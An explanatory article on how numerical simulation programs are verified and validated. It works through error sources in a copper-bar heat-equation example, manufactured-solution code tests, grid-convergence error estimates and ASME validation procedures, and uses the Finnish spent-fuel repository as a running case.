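# Verification, validation and the credibility of numerical simulation models

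## How a numerical simulation is made and where it can go wrong

A numerical simulation is a computer program that approximates, step by step, the behaviour of a mathematical model, which is a set of equations describing a real system. Engineers use simulations to design aircraft, climate scientists use them to project warming, and a few forecasting groups use them to estimate how fast AI will improve. The two main kinds of check on these programs are verification, which tests whether the program solves its chosen equations correctly and accurately enough, and validation, which measures how well the results agree with the real system for a stated use. Engineers, earth scientists and philosophers disagree about how much these checks can establish.

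In October 2026 Finland's government licensed the world's first repository for spent nuclear fuel. The waste company Posiva may now dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, in about 3,300 canisters, in the bedrock at Olkiluoto (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). The facility is meant to keep the fuel safe for at least 100,000 years and as many as a million (World Nuclear News, *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, 2026). Nobody can run a trial that long, so the case for safety has to rely on calculation.

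One of the calculations concerns the heat from spent fuel, which stays hot for a long time. Each canister is surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and seals the hole. The designers want the clay to stay below 100 °C so that it remains chemically stable, which limits how closely the canisters can stand. Posiva's *Thermal analysis of repository for spent EPR type fuel* (2005) lowered the permitted calculated temperature to 90 °C, because the conductivity of the rock and the heat output of the fuel were uncertain, and arrived at spacings between 7.7 and 10.9 metres. Rutqvist and Tsang (2024), in *Modeling nuclear waste disposal in crystalline rocks at the Forsmark and Olkiluoto*, ran an independent simulation, partly funded by the Swedish and Finnish regulators. With canisters 9 metres apart, they got a peak of 76 °C if water moves easily through the rock and 94 °C if it does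 not. The higher figure exceeds Posiva's 90 °C, though the comparison is loose because the 2005 analysis covered an early layout and one kind of fuel. It is still six degrees below the 100 °C limit, but whether that margin is enough depends on how wrong the simulation might be.

### Heat in a copper bar

The errors that can enter such a calculation are easier to see in a smaller one, such as calculating how hot the middle of a copper bar is after 1,000 seconds. The bar is one metre long, and its ends touch two metal blocks that stay at 20 °C. At the start, the middle is at 120 °C, and the temperature falls towards both ends in the shape of half a sine wave.

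The usual mathematical model is the heat equation:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is temperature, t is time and x is position along the bar. According to the equation, a point cools when it is hotter than the average of its immediate surroundings and warms when it is colder. The thermal diffusivity, α, determines how fast this happens; for copper it is roughly 10⁻⁴ square metres per second.

**Model-form error** enters at this stage, before any computation, if the equations themselves are wrong or incomplete. The heat equation here lets heat leave only through the ends of the bar, but an uninsulated bar also loses heat to the air along its whole length. With a typical textbook value for that loss, the middle of a bar two centimetres thick in still air at 20 °C would be at about 41 °C after 1,000 seconds, whereas the heat equation alone gives 57 °C.

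Repository modellers face the same kind of choice. A report for SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, lists some of the options: one, two or three dimensions; constant or varying material properties; and conduction alone or conduction with evaporation and condensation of water. The last choice matters at Olkiluoto. Rutqvist and Tsang's higher temperature arises because clay in tight rock stays dry for thousands of years, and dry clay conducts heat poorly. A program that modelled only conduction, with a fixed thermal conductivity for the clay, would not have shown the difference.

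**Uncertain parameters** are the next source of error. If α could be 10% higher or lower than the handbook value, the heat equation gives temperatures from about 54 to 61 °C. For rock the uncertainty can be larger. The Geological Survey of Finland's *In situ determination of the thermal properties of rocks in drillholes* describes a probe that heats the wall of a drillhole at Olkiluoto for six hours and records the rise in temperature. It gave conductivities some 15 to 20% higher than laboratory measurements on core samples, partly because the rock conducts heat better along its layers than across them and the two methods measured different directions. The apparent uncertainty in the parameter is therefore partly a model-form error, because a single conductivity cannot describe rock whose conductivity depends on direction. SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's spent fuel, adds that the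 conductivity of Olkiluoto rock also falls slightly as the rock warms.

### Grid, program and run

A computer cannot handle the infinitely many points of a continuous bar. Discretisation replaces them with a finite grid, and replaces continuous time with steps. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, works through the simplest scheme for this very equation. If Tᵢ is the temperature at grid point i, the value one time step later is

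new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + r (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁), with r = αΔt/Δx²

where Δx is the distance between grid points and Δt the length of a step. Expanding each term as a Taylor series (a sum of ever higher derivatives) shows that the scheme really solves the heat equation plus some leftover terms. Together these make up the truncation error, and the largest of them shrink in proportion to Δt and to the square of Δx. The resulting gap between the computed answer and the exact solution of the equation is the **discretisation error**.

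For this starting temperature the exact solution is a textbook formula, and it gives 57.27 °C. The scheme gives the following:

| Grid spacing | Time step | Middle of the bar after 1,000 s | Discretisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 40 s | 56.84 °C | −0.43 °C |
| 5 cm | 10 s | 57.16 °C | −0.11 °C |
| 2.5 cm | 2.5 s | 57.24 °C | −0.03 °C |

Each time the grid spacing is halved and the time step is cut to a quarter, the error also falls to about a quarter. The error is thus roughly proportional to the spacing raised to the power of two, and this power is called the order of accuracy. The time step also has an upper limit, which is 50 seconds on the coarsest grid. Longer steps make small errors grow from one step to the next until they swamp the answer.

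In the bar, the discretisation error is trivial compared with the others, but this isn't always so. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea oil and gas platform, sprang a leak and sank near Stavanger, at a cost of about $700 million. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the sinking to a combination of two errors, a serious inaccuracy in the finite element analysis (a method that divides a structure into small pieces) and a poor arrangement of the steel reinforcement. The analysis used standard equations for elastic materials but underestimated the shear stresses in a critical joint by 47%. After the accident, engineers used a more careful analysis to calculate that the design would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the depth of about 65 metres at which the real wall had failed.

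**Coding mistakes** enter when somebody turns the scheme into a program. A common one in a program like this is to overwrite the old temperatures while working along the bar, so that each point is updated using its left-hand neighbour's new value instead of the old one. The program runs without an error message and draws a smooth, plausible cooling curve, but the mistake effectively divides α by 1 − r. With r at 0.4, as in all three rows of the table, the bar cools as if its diffusivity were two-thirds higher, and the middle comes out at about 39 °C. A finer grid doesn't help, because the results still converge to the wrong temperature.

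Running the program introduces **round-off error**, because computers store only a limited number of digits. In Roy's example, 3.0 × (1.0/3.0) often comes out as 0.9999999 in single precision. Such errors hardly matter for the bar at ordinary precision, but they matter a great deal with the 16-bit numbers that much machine-learning hardware uses, which hold about three decimal digits. Suppose the program stores temperatures as degrees above the blocks and takes steps of a tenth of a second. Each step should lower every value by about 0.01 per cent. That is too little to change the last digit, so the computer rounds each new value back to the old one and the simulated bar never cools. *Effects of round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding* (Croci and Giles, 2020) showed that under ordinary rounding, simulations of the heat equation always stall in this way once the time step is small enough.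 Up to that point, rounding error grows as the step shrinks, so shrinking the step to reduce discretisation error makes round-off worse. Larger programs often have iterative error too, because they solve their equations by repeated approximation and stop before the approximation is perfect.

The last type of error is **misread output**. The program stores temperatures as degrees above that of the blocks, so its answer is 37. Someone who reports this as "37 °C" is wrong by 20 degrees, even though the program is correct. For this reason, Roy includes checks on input files and on the processing of results in verification.

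### Verification, validation, calibration and prediction

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking only the mathematics, although in everyday English it means much the same as "validation". For the bar, this means comparing the program's result with the 57.27 °C given by the formula and confirming that the error shrinks at the expected rate. Roy divides verification into two parts. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, and its results generally hold while the same options are in use. Solution verification estimates the numerical error of a particular run, so the analyst has to repeat it for every run that differs much from earlier ones. Complicated equations rarely have exact formulas for their solutions, so engineers use manufactured solutions, which are test problems they work out backwards from a chosen answer.

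Validation compares the program's results with measurements of the real bar. Suppose the bar has no insulation and a thermometer at its middle reads 41 °C after 1,000 seconds. The correct program gives 57 °C, which is 16 degrees too high, a fair measure of the error caused by leaving out heat loss. The faulty program gives 39 °C, only two degrees too low, because its own error nearly cancels the one from the missing heat loss. Anyone who skipped verification would prefer the faulty program, which is why engineers want verification to come first.

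Validation is also always for a particular use. To verify and validate Rutqvist and Tsang's simulator, modellers have run it on benchmark problems and against other codes, and have compared it with laboratory and large field experiments. Even so, Rutqvist and Tsang have relatively high confidence in the temperatures it predicts for the first 1,000 years, but much less in its predictions of damage to the rock around the canisters, for which they list large uncertainties in the initial stress, the swelling of the clay and the strength of the rock.

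Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches known data. In the Finnish drillhole work, for example, the conductivity is the value that makes a heat-conduction model fit the probe's readings. Raising α for the copper bar by about 59% would likewise make the correct program give exactly 41 °C. Prediction means using the model for a case that nobody has measured, such as a bar two metres long with the same starting temperatures in the middle and at the ends. The calibrated program gives 88 °C for this bar after 1,000 seconds, but a bar that loses heat through its sides would be at 64 °C. The higher α made up for the missing heat loss in the original bar, but the effects of α and heat loss change differently with length.

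When a parameter is uncertain, modellers often use Monte Carlo sampling. They give the parameter a probability distribution, then run the model thousands of times, each time with a value drawn at random. If α has a standard deviation of 5%, about 95% of the runs for the one-metre bar fall between 54 and 61 °C. The method suits the rock at a repository, since SKB's 2009 strategy for spacing canisters starts from site descriptions that give conductivity as a distribution for each body of rock. Forecasting models use the same technique with growth rates or dates. The spread of results reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller included. The uninsulated bar, at 41 °C, lies far outside the range because variation of this size in α cannot make up for the heat loss missing from the model.

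### Why anyone asks for evidence

Simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026). The mathematician John von Neumann, an early advocate, observed that physicists were doing many difficult experiments merely to learn what theory should have told them. Most sciences now use simulation, often where data are sparse and experiments are impractical or unethical. This creates a problem for regulators, who receive a simulation in place of the test they would otherwise have requested. Lenz's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2022) reported that, according to a 2021 draft by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical device submissions often gave no clear reason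 to find their models credible. The FDA's final version, published under the same title in 2023, recommends a framework for giving such reasons. Finland's licence requires Posiva to submit an updated justification of long-term safety within ten years.

There are three main views of what such a justification could consist of. Engineers hold that credibility comes from thorough verification and validation, with a stated accuracy for a stated use. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues argued in 1994 that nobody can validate, in the strict sense, a model of an open system, meaning a system whose relevant inputs and influences are not all known and fixed. The philosopher Eric Winsberg holds that scientists build trust in simulation results piece by piece, from theory, techniques with a good record and whatever data they have. He calls this process sanctioning.

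These answers differ on whether anyone can check the program separately from the equations. The engineering scheme requires this, but Winsberg doubts that it is possible. The answers also differ on whether a good match with past data, such as the calibrated bar's perfect match at 41 °C, gives any reason to trust a forecast.

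## The engineering view: testing whether a program solves its equations

Engineers argue for checking a program separately from its equations. A set of equations with specified starting and boundary values has an exact solution, even if nobody can calculate it and the equations describe nothing real. Whether the program's output approaches that solution as the grid gets finer is a mathematical question, so measurements of a real bar or aircraft do not affect the answer.

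Roache (1998), a consultant in computational fluid dynamics, argued in *Verification of Codes and Calculations* that developers can and should finish verifying a code without any experiments. "Verification and validation are as distinct as mathematics and physics," he wrote. One reason is that experiments are a poor tool for finding bugs, because wind-tunnel data may disagree with data from another tunnel or even from the previous run in the same one.

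Roache (2019) later added another reason, reproducibility, in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*. Suppose a team's program contains an unnoticed error and still matches an experiment, as the faulty copper-bar program nearly did. The team will announce that its model works, but it has tested the model plus the error, and another team that programs the same model correctly will get different results. With turbulence models, for example, it has been difficult to reproduce one code's results using another that supposedly contained the same model, partly because of coding errors and partly because the developers had not fully documented what they did.

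The argument depends on a narrow meaning of "verification". For Roache, a program that crashes has not failed verification, because it has not given anyone a wrong answer. Version control, documentation and reading the source code are useful, but they belong to quality assurance. Verification concerns only accuracy, which Roache thinks developers can settle for good, much as a mathematician proves the quadratic formula once. In *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004) describe a continuing debate on this point. Some specialists see verification as evidence that accumulates without ever being complete. Roy and colleagues side with Roache, as long as the code and the options in use don't change. Neither side expects a formal proof that a large simulation program is correct.

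Verifying the code still leaves the error of any particular run unknown. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026), a paper on teaching pages made with generative AI, describes a page with a solver whose error should fall 16-fold when the time step halves. The measured ratios were 16.3 and 16.2, so the algorithm was right. When the developers tested the user controls on all the pages at extreme and random settings, some runs still missed their accuracy targets. The code was correct, but the grid or step in each of those runs was too coarse.

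### Consistency, stability and convergence

A scheme is consistent if its discrete equations approach the original ones as the grid spacing and time step shrink to zero. The copper-bar scheme is consistent because its leftover terms vanish in this limit. The version that overwrites old temperatures too early is not, because with r held fixed it approaches a heat equation with the wrong diffusivity.

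Stability means that errors don't grow as the run proceeds, which for the copper bar requires a short enough time step. Convergence means that the computed answer approaches the exact solution as the grid gets finer. The user wants convergence, but nobody can observe it directly without knowing the exact solution.

The Lax equivalence theorem gets around this for linear initial-value problems that are well posed, meaning that they have exactly one solution and that a small change in the starting data changes it only slightly. For these problems, a consistent scheme converges if and only if it is stable. The copper bar shows roughly why. Each time step adds an error equal to the truncation error multiplied by Δt. If later steps don't amplify these errors, after 1,000 seconds they add up to at most 1,000 times the largest truncation error, which goes to zero as the grid gets finer. The theorem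 is useful because mathematicians can often prove consistency and stability on paper.

Its weakness is that it covers only linear problems. In a linear problem without sources, the sum of two solutions is another solution. The heat equation has this property when conductivity is constant, but not when conductivity changes with temperature, as it does slightly in the rock at Olkiluoto. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of air and water, are not linear either. Roache accepts that there is therefore no proof of convergence for realistic systems. Engineers instead test for convergence by running the program on a series of grids and measuring how fast the error falls. To measure the error, they need an exact solution to a problem as complicated as the ones the program will face.

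### How to manufacture a solution

Exact solutions from textbooks usually come from simplified problems, and the simplification can remove the terms that need testing. In Couette flow, a fluid lies between two plates, one of which slides past the other. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so its second derivative is zero, which makes the friction term in the equations zero too. A program with a badly wrong coefficient in that term would still reproduce the flow. According to Roache, some early claims about the accuracy of commercial flow programs relied on comparisons like this.

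Roache and Steinberg found a way around the shortage in 1984. Their program, about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran written by algebra software, fitted three-dimensional grids to curved shapes. Nobody could have checked the code by reading it, so they tested it with what later became known as manufactured solutions.

Veluri, Roy and Luke (2012), in *Comprehensive Code Verification Techniques for Finite Volume CFD Codes*, go through the procedure for the same heat equation that describes the copper bar:

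1. Choose the equation, here ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x².
2. Choose a solution, here T = T₀ exp(t/t₀) sin(πx/L), where L is the length of the bar and T₀ and t₀ are constants. This describes a bar that gets hotter exponentially for ever, which is absurd physically but perfectly good for the test.
3. Put the solution into the equation. The two sides don't match, and the difference is (1/t₀ + απ²/L²)T. Add this to the right-hand side as a source term, as if a heater were warming every point of the bar at exactly that rate. The chosen T is now an exact solution of the modified equation.
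4. Run the program with the source term on several grids, taking the starting and boundary values from the chosen solution.
5. Subtract the exact solution from each result to get the error.
6. Compare the rate at which the error shrinks with the rate that theory predicts for the scheme.

The solution has to be smooth and exercise every term of the equation. The terms should be similar in size, because a large one can hide a mistake in a small one. For the one-metre copper bar, setting t₀ to 1,000 seconds makes the two parts of the source term almost equal, at 0.00100 and 0.00099 per second. When Veluri and colleagues tested a program for gas flow, they gave the gas a viscosity of 10 N·s/m², about half a million times that of air, so that the friction terms would be similar in size to the others.

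Developers still use the method routinely. *HORSES3D-GPU* (2026) describes a flow solver that was moved to graphics processors. Tests with a manufactured solution showed that the error still fell at the designed rate, and the results matched those from ordinary processors to double precision. The method's main practical drawback is that the program must accept arbitrary source terms, so developers sometimes have to rewrite parts of it.

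### A one per cent mistake

A small example shows why the test needs more than one grid. The equation −u″ = f between x = 0 and x = 1, with u equal to zero at both ends, describes the steady temperature of a bar with a heat source inside it. If we choose u = sin(πx) as the solution, then f = π² sin(πx), and the exact value of u at the midpoint is 1.

With grid spacing h, the usual central-difference scheme is

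−(uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁)/h² = fᵢ

For this f, the scheme's midpoint value is π²h² / (4 sin²(πh/2)), or approximately 1 + π²h²/12, so the error should fall to a quarter when h halves. If a programmer mistakenly multiplies the second difference, the left-hand side, by 1.01, every computed value is divided by 1.01.

| Grid spacing | Correct program | Error | Program with the mistake | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
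| 0.1 | 1.0083 | +0.0083 | 0.9983 | −0.0017 |
| 0.05 | 1.0021 | +0.0021 | 0.9921 | −0.0079 |
| 0.025 | 1.0005 | +0.0005 | 0.9906 | −0.0094 |

On the coarsest grid the faulty program is almost five times as accurate as the correct one, because discretisation makes its answer 0.8% too high, the mistake makes it 1% too low, and the two errors nearly cancel. Anyone who compared the programs on that grid alone would pick the wrong one. On finer grids the discretisation error shrinks but the effect of the mistake doesn't, so the faulty program's answer converges to 1/1.01, or 0.9901.

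The observed order of accuracy puts a number on this. With r as the ratio of the coarse spacing to the fine one (a different r from the one in the copper-bar scheme), it is

p = ln(coarse-grid error / fine-grid error) / ln r

using the sizes of the errors. From the first two rows, the correct program gives ln(0.0083/0.0021)/ln 2, or about 2, as theory predicts. The faulty one gives about −2.2, because its error grew.

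Roy ranks four ways of judging a code, from weakest to strongest: asking an expert whether the output looks right, measuring the error on one problem, checking that the error shrinks with refinement, and checking that it shrinks at the predicted rate. The faulty program would probably pass the first two on the coarse grid, since its curve is smooth and its error is under 0.2%, but it fails the third. Other mistakes show up only in the fourth. In tests of a commercial groundwater program that Roache reported in 1998, a less accurate formula in one corner cell reduced the observed convergence from second order to first, although the answers still converged to the right values.

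A mismatch doesn't always mean a bug. *A Jacobian-free Newton-Krylov method for high-order cell-centred finite volume solid mechanics* (2026) reports tests of a program that computes how solids deform. In one version, the displacement error first shrank at third order, as expected, then at second order on finer meshes, while the stresses kept their expected order throughout. In such cases, the theoretical prediction may be too optimistic. Roache advises continuing to use the code but claiming only the order that the tests have shown.

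### Salari and Knupp's blind test

The 1.01 mistake is a convenient example because everyone knows where it is. In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Salari and Knupp (2000), working at Sandia National Laboratories, tried the method on mistakes the tester did not know about. Salari had already written and verified a program for the time-dependent compressible and incompressible Navier–Stokes equations. Knupp put mistakes into it, and Salari then tested the altered versions with manufactured solutions.

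There were 21 cases. One was a placebo in which Knupp had changed nothing, and several had errors outside the solver, such as a wrong time step or a mistake in processing the output. According to Roache, Salari caught all ten of the coding errors that would have affected accuracy, along with several less serious ones. Several purely formal mistakes went undetected, as both researchers had expected, because these did not change the order of convergence.

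This is good evidence that the method is sensitive, although it comes from one program and one tester, who knew the code intimately. Ten mistakes is also a small sample. If the method caught only 74% of such mistakes, it would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. And Knupp chose the mistakes by hand, so they may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident.

The method has also found accidental errors. Roache reports that a researcher named Pautz applied it to a radiation transport program and found errors in the input routines and in the treatment of some boundary data. In another case, the error was in the testing tools. Algebra software had written the source terms with single-precision constants inside double-precision code, which spoiled the first round of results.

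Roy concluded in a 2015 review that users generally shouldn't assume developers have run these tests on a commercial, open-source or government code. Roache endorsed that conclusion in a 2019 chapter.

### Estimating the error of one run

Solution verification has no known exact answer to compare the simulation against. The most widely applicable approach is Richardson extrapolation, which Lewis Fry Richardson used early in the twentieth century to improve hand calculations of the stresses in a masonry dam.

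Suppose the error is proportional to the grid spacing raised to the power p. If f₁ is the result on the fine grid and f₂ the result on a grid r times coarser, the coarse error is rᵖ times the fine one. The difference f₂ − f₁ is therefore rᵖ − 1 times the fine-grid error, and subtracting that error from f₁ gives an estimate of the exact value:

f_exact ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1)

For the copper bar, the two finest grids gave 57.24 and 57.16 °C. With p = 2 and r = 2, the correction is a third of the difference, or about 0.03 °C. The estimate is therefore 57.27 °C, which matches the exact formula.

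The denominator strongly affects the error estimate. Roy considers two runs whose results differ by 5%. If the method is third-order and the grid spacing has halved, the estimated error is 0.71%. If the method is first-order and the spacing has shrunk only by a factor of 1.5, the estimate is 9.1%. Researchers who report only the difference between results on two grids can make it as small as they like by choosing nearly identical grids.

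Roache proposed the grid convergence index in 1994, in *Perspective*, so that everyone would report such studies in the same way. It turns the estimate into an error band:

GCI = F |f₂ − f₁| / (|f₁| (rᵖ − 1))

F is a safety factor. With F = 1, the true value is about as likely to lie outside the band as inside it. Roache recommends F = 3 for studies with two grids, where the analyst has to assume p, and 1.25 for careful studies with three or more, where the results themselves give it:

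p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on NASA's website, gives a worked example for the pressure recovery of a supersonic air inlet, which is the share of the incoming air's total pressure that the inlet preserves. Three grids, each with half the spacing of the last, gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79, a little below the theoretical 2. Extrapolation gives 0.97130, and the index for the finest grid is 0.103%. An analyst with only the two finest grids would have assumed p = 2, used F = 3 and reported a band of 0.20%.

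The tutorial then checks whether the grids are in the asymptotic range, where they are fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. It divides the index for the two coarser grids by rᵖ times the index for the two finer ones, gets 1.002, and concludes that the grids are well within the range. But this check can't show whether they are. Because p is calculated from the same three results, the ratio simplifies to f₁/f₂, which is close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close to each other. If the coarsest grid had given 0.96600, the observed order would have been only 0.37, and the ratio would still have been 1.002. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is a better check, and adding a fourth grid is better still.

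The evidence for the index is fairly good when the grids are fine enough. In a study Roy cites, Eça and Hoekstra used at least sixteen grids for each of a wide range of flow problems and found that a safety factor of 1.25 worked well on the finer grids. Cadafalch and colleagues also got good results on five test cases. Roy warns that no safety factor is sure to be large enough when the grids are far from the asymptotic range.

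None of this can replace code verification. Suppose we apply the same formulas to the program with the 1.01 mistake, using the three values in the table but not the exact answer. The observed order is 2.0, which looks perfect, the extrapolated value is 0.9901, and the index is about 0.06%. But the real error on the finest grid is 0.94%, some fifteen times larger than the index, because the results are converging to the solution of the wrong equation.

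### Where the tests run out

Tests with manufactured solutions can miss a mistake that leaves the order of accuracy unchanged. Many of these mistakes are harmless, such as one that slows an equation solver without changing its answer. Others are in options that the test never switched on. Roache gives the example of a variable that should hold decimals but stores whole numbers, a mistake the test will miss if it happens to use a whole number. Large codes have so many combinations of options that testing all of them is a serious burden.

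The method also does not test the choice of equation. *spectroxide* (2026), which describes a program for calculating distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, points out that the test certifies the discretisation of the equation as coded, whether or not that equation is physically correct. If the programmer in the earlier example had believed that 1.01 belonged in the equation, the source term would have contained it too, and the program would have passed.

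Some approximation errors don't depend on the grid. A simulation of a wing has to cut off the surrounding air at some distance, and the error from doing so stays the same however fine the grid becomes. To estimate this error, engineers have to move the boundary and see how much the answer changes.

The theory behind orders of accuracy assumes smooth solutions, but in a shock wave the pressure changes almost instantaneously. Schemes that are nominally third- or fourth-order can drop to first order behind a shock once the grid is fine enough, so an observed order of 1 is no longer evidence of a bug. In 2004 Roy called manufactured solutions with shocks an open research problem. Researchers have since devised versions that split the calculation at the jump. Developers can also test the shock-handling part of a program on its own, but they must then argue that the parts don't interfere with each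 other, which outsiders may find hard to check. Richardson extrapolation also fails near a shock, though the NPARC Alliance still considers it usable for quantities that depend on the whole flow, such as pressure recovery.

Machine-learned models are even harder to test. A neural network's error depends on its training data and on where training stops, so there may be no predicted rate to compare it with. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) recommends repeating the training with different samples of data and reporting how much the error varies. Conventional simulation code written by a language model is much easier to test, because the usual tests still apply. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such code, argues that these tests are especially valuable for it because they help show what kind of mistake the model has made.

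For many large simulations, the main obstacle is computing time. Halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the number of grid points by eight. If the time step must also halve, the run takes sixteen times as long. With the copper-bar scheme, whose time step must fall to a quarter, it would take thirty-two times as long. Analysts often coarsen the grid instead by removing every second grid line, which takes little computing time but may leave the coarse grid outside the asymptotic range. Even a fine grid may not be enough. Roache's 1998 paper cites a simulation of jets in a crossflow whose results still depended on the grid at 2.4 million grid points, a large number at the time.

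In some atmosphere and ocean models, refining the grid changes the equations too. These models compute large eddies directly and use an approximate formula for eddies smaller than the grid. If the analyst refines the grid but doesn't adjust the formula, the program counts some eddies twice.

Monte Carlo studies multiply the computation required. The safety assessment for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for nuclear waste in New Mexico, needed hundreds to thousands of runs, and refining the grid for each was not feasible. Roache suggested finding an indicator of error that takes little computation and needs only one grid, such as how badly a run fails to conserve energy. Analysts would do full refinement studies on a few cases, establish how the indicator relates to the error they care about, and then rely on it for similar runs.

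## The engineering view: measuring a model's accuracy for a stated use

A program that solves its equations exactly may still be solving the wrong ones, and validation is meant to show how far off they are. Engineers treat it as a matter of degree. The US Department of Defense in 1994 defined validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world from the perspective of its intended uses, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics adopted that definition in 1998. In *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2000) think the usual paraphrase, "Did you solve the correct mathematical model?", is misleading because it implies that models are either correct or incorrect. No model of a complicated machine is correct in every respect, so users need to know how large the error is.

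The intended use matters because an error can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. The heat equation predicted 57 °C at the middle of the uninsulated copper bar when the real temperature was 41 °C. That prediction is accurate enough to check whether the bar is still above 30 °C, but not whether it has dropped below 50 °C. Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, therefore wants modellers to specify the accuracy they need before they start building a model, or very soon afterwards. Otherwise they can look at the results first and decide that whatever accuracy they got is enough.

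Software engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that a program meets its written requirements. Oberkampf and Trucano note that the nuclear reactor safety community adopted this definition too. Under this definition, a code can be "validated" without being compared with an experiment, unless the requirements call for it.

### Testing the parts before the whole

The most direct way to test a model is to run the complete system under realistic conditions and compare the results with the model's predictions. But full-scale tests are expensive and usually produce poor data. According to Oberkampf and Trucano, the testers leave many of the simulation's inputs unmeasured and generally don't analyze experimental uncertainty. Some full-scale tests can't be done at all, such as putting a nuclear weapon through a transport crash and fire.

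Engineers therefore break the system into tiers and test each one. In Oberkampf and Trucano's example, the top tier is a complete hypersonic cruise missile. Below it are subsystems made of real flight hardware, such as the heat shield together with the metal skin underneath. The next tier has benchmark cases, which use specially built hardware and combine two or three physical effects, such as turbulent flow over a surface that wears away in the heat. The bottom tier has unit problems, each with a single effect in a simple shape. One of these is heat conduction in a material that conducts better in some directions than in others, a property that also complicated the measurements at Olkiluoto.

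The quality of the data improves towards the bottom, where a university laboratory can measure every input accurately, but the resemblance to the real missile gets weaker. The best evidence is therefore about individual parts, although the decision concerns the whole missile. Oberkampf and Trucano admit that the approach "rests heavily on linear system thinking", meaning that confidence in the parts is supposed to add up to confidence in the system. It works less well when the parts interact strongly. For example, vibration of the missile's structure can affect where the air flowing over it becomes turbulent, and a wind-tunnel test with a rigid model would not show this.

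### Experiments for the benefit of the code

A validation experiment measures how well a program predicts. Most other experiments are meant to discover something about a physical process, find the value of a parameter or see whether a product works. In a validation experiment, in Oberkampf and Trucano's phrase, "the code is the customer", and this changes how the experimenters work.

Experimenters have to measure everything the program needs as input. For a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, this includes its dimensions as built, how it bends under load and how the incoming air varies across the tunnel. Published experiments often omit such details. The person running the simulation then has to guess the missing values, and the effect of a bad guess looks just like an error in the numerical model.

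The two teams should design the experiment together but obtain their results separately. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend giving the modellers a full description of the conditions, exactly as the experiment was run, and withholding the measurements until they have submitted their results with an error estimate. Modellers can easily adjust a program to fit data they have seen, sometimes without realising it. Some also ask why they should refine the grid further when the code already agrees with the experiment, but stopping at the coarsest grid would have hidden the 1.01 mistake in the previous section. Oberkampf and Trucano also advise keeping managers out of the first comparison, so that neither team can tell them how far off the other was.

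What the experimenters measure also matters. The total force on a wing is fairly easy to predict because local errors tend to average out. A simulation may need 100 to 1,000 times as many grid points to predict the heat flowing into each part of the surface equally well. A good match on force is therefore weak evidence that the simulation predicts heating well, and the experimenters should measure both if they can.

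Finally, the measurements also have errors, and experimenters tend to underestimate the systematic ones. Oberkampf and Trucano cite a paper by the statistician W. J. Youden, who listed 15 measurements of the average distance between the Earth and the Sun from 1895 to 1961. Each new value fell outside the uncertainty range that the previous experimenter had given. Oberkampf and his colleagues found that uneven airflow accounted for up to 90% of the total measurement uncertainty in three hypersonic wind tunnels. Repeating a test at the same spot in the same tunnel would never reveal this kind of error, so they recommend running the same experiment in more than one facility.

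### Calculating a range for the model's error

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets out a procedure for comparing simulations with measurements in its standard V&V 20, now listed as VVUQ 20. The procedure is stricter than the common practice of plotting both on one graph and declaring "good agreement". The standard's current edition dates from 2009, and ASME reaffirmed it in 2021, according to its *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025).

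Suppose a simulation gives 105 for some quantity and the measured value is 100. The comparison error, E, is the difference between them, which is 5. It combines several errors:

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The first, δ_model, is the model-form error, which the analyst wants to know. The others are the numerical error, the error caused by wrong input values and the error in the measured data. Nobody knows their exact values, but analysts can estimate how large each is likely to be. Here the standard uncertainties are 1 for the numerical solution, 3 for the inputs and 2 for the data. If the three are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

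u_val = √(1² + 3² + 2²) = √14 ≈ 3.7

The model-form error then lies in the range E ± k·u_val, where k is a coverage factor. With k = 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence if the errors follow a bell curve, the range is about −2.5% to 12.5%. The model might be slightly too low, exactly right or 12% too high, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

The calculation also shows where more work would help. Halving the input uncertainty would reduce u_val from 3.7 to 2.7. Eliminating the numerical error would reduce it only to 3.6, so a finer grid would waste computing time.

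The result is much clearer for the uninsulated copper bar, where the comparison error is 16 degrees. If the standard uncertainty is 5% for α and half a degree for the thermometer, u_val is about 1.9 degrees, nearly all of it from α. The model-form error is then between 12 and 20 degrees, so the engineer can be confident that something is missing from the equations.

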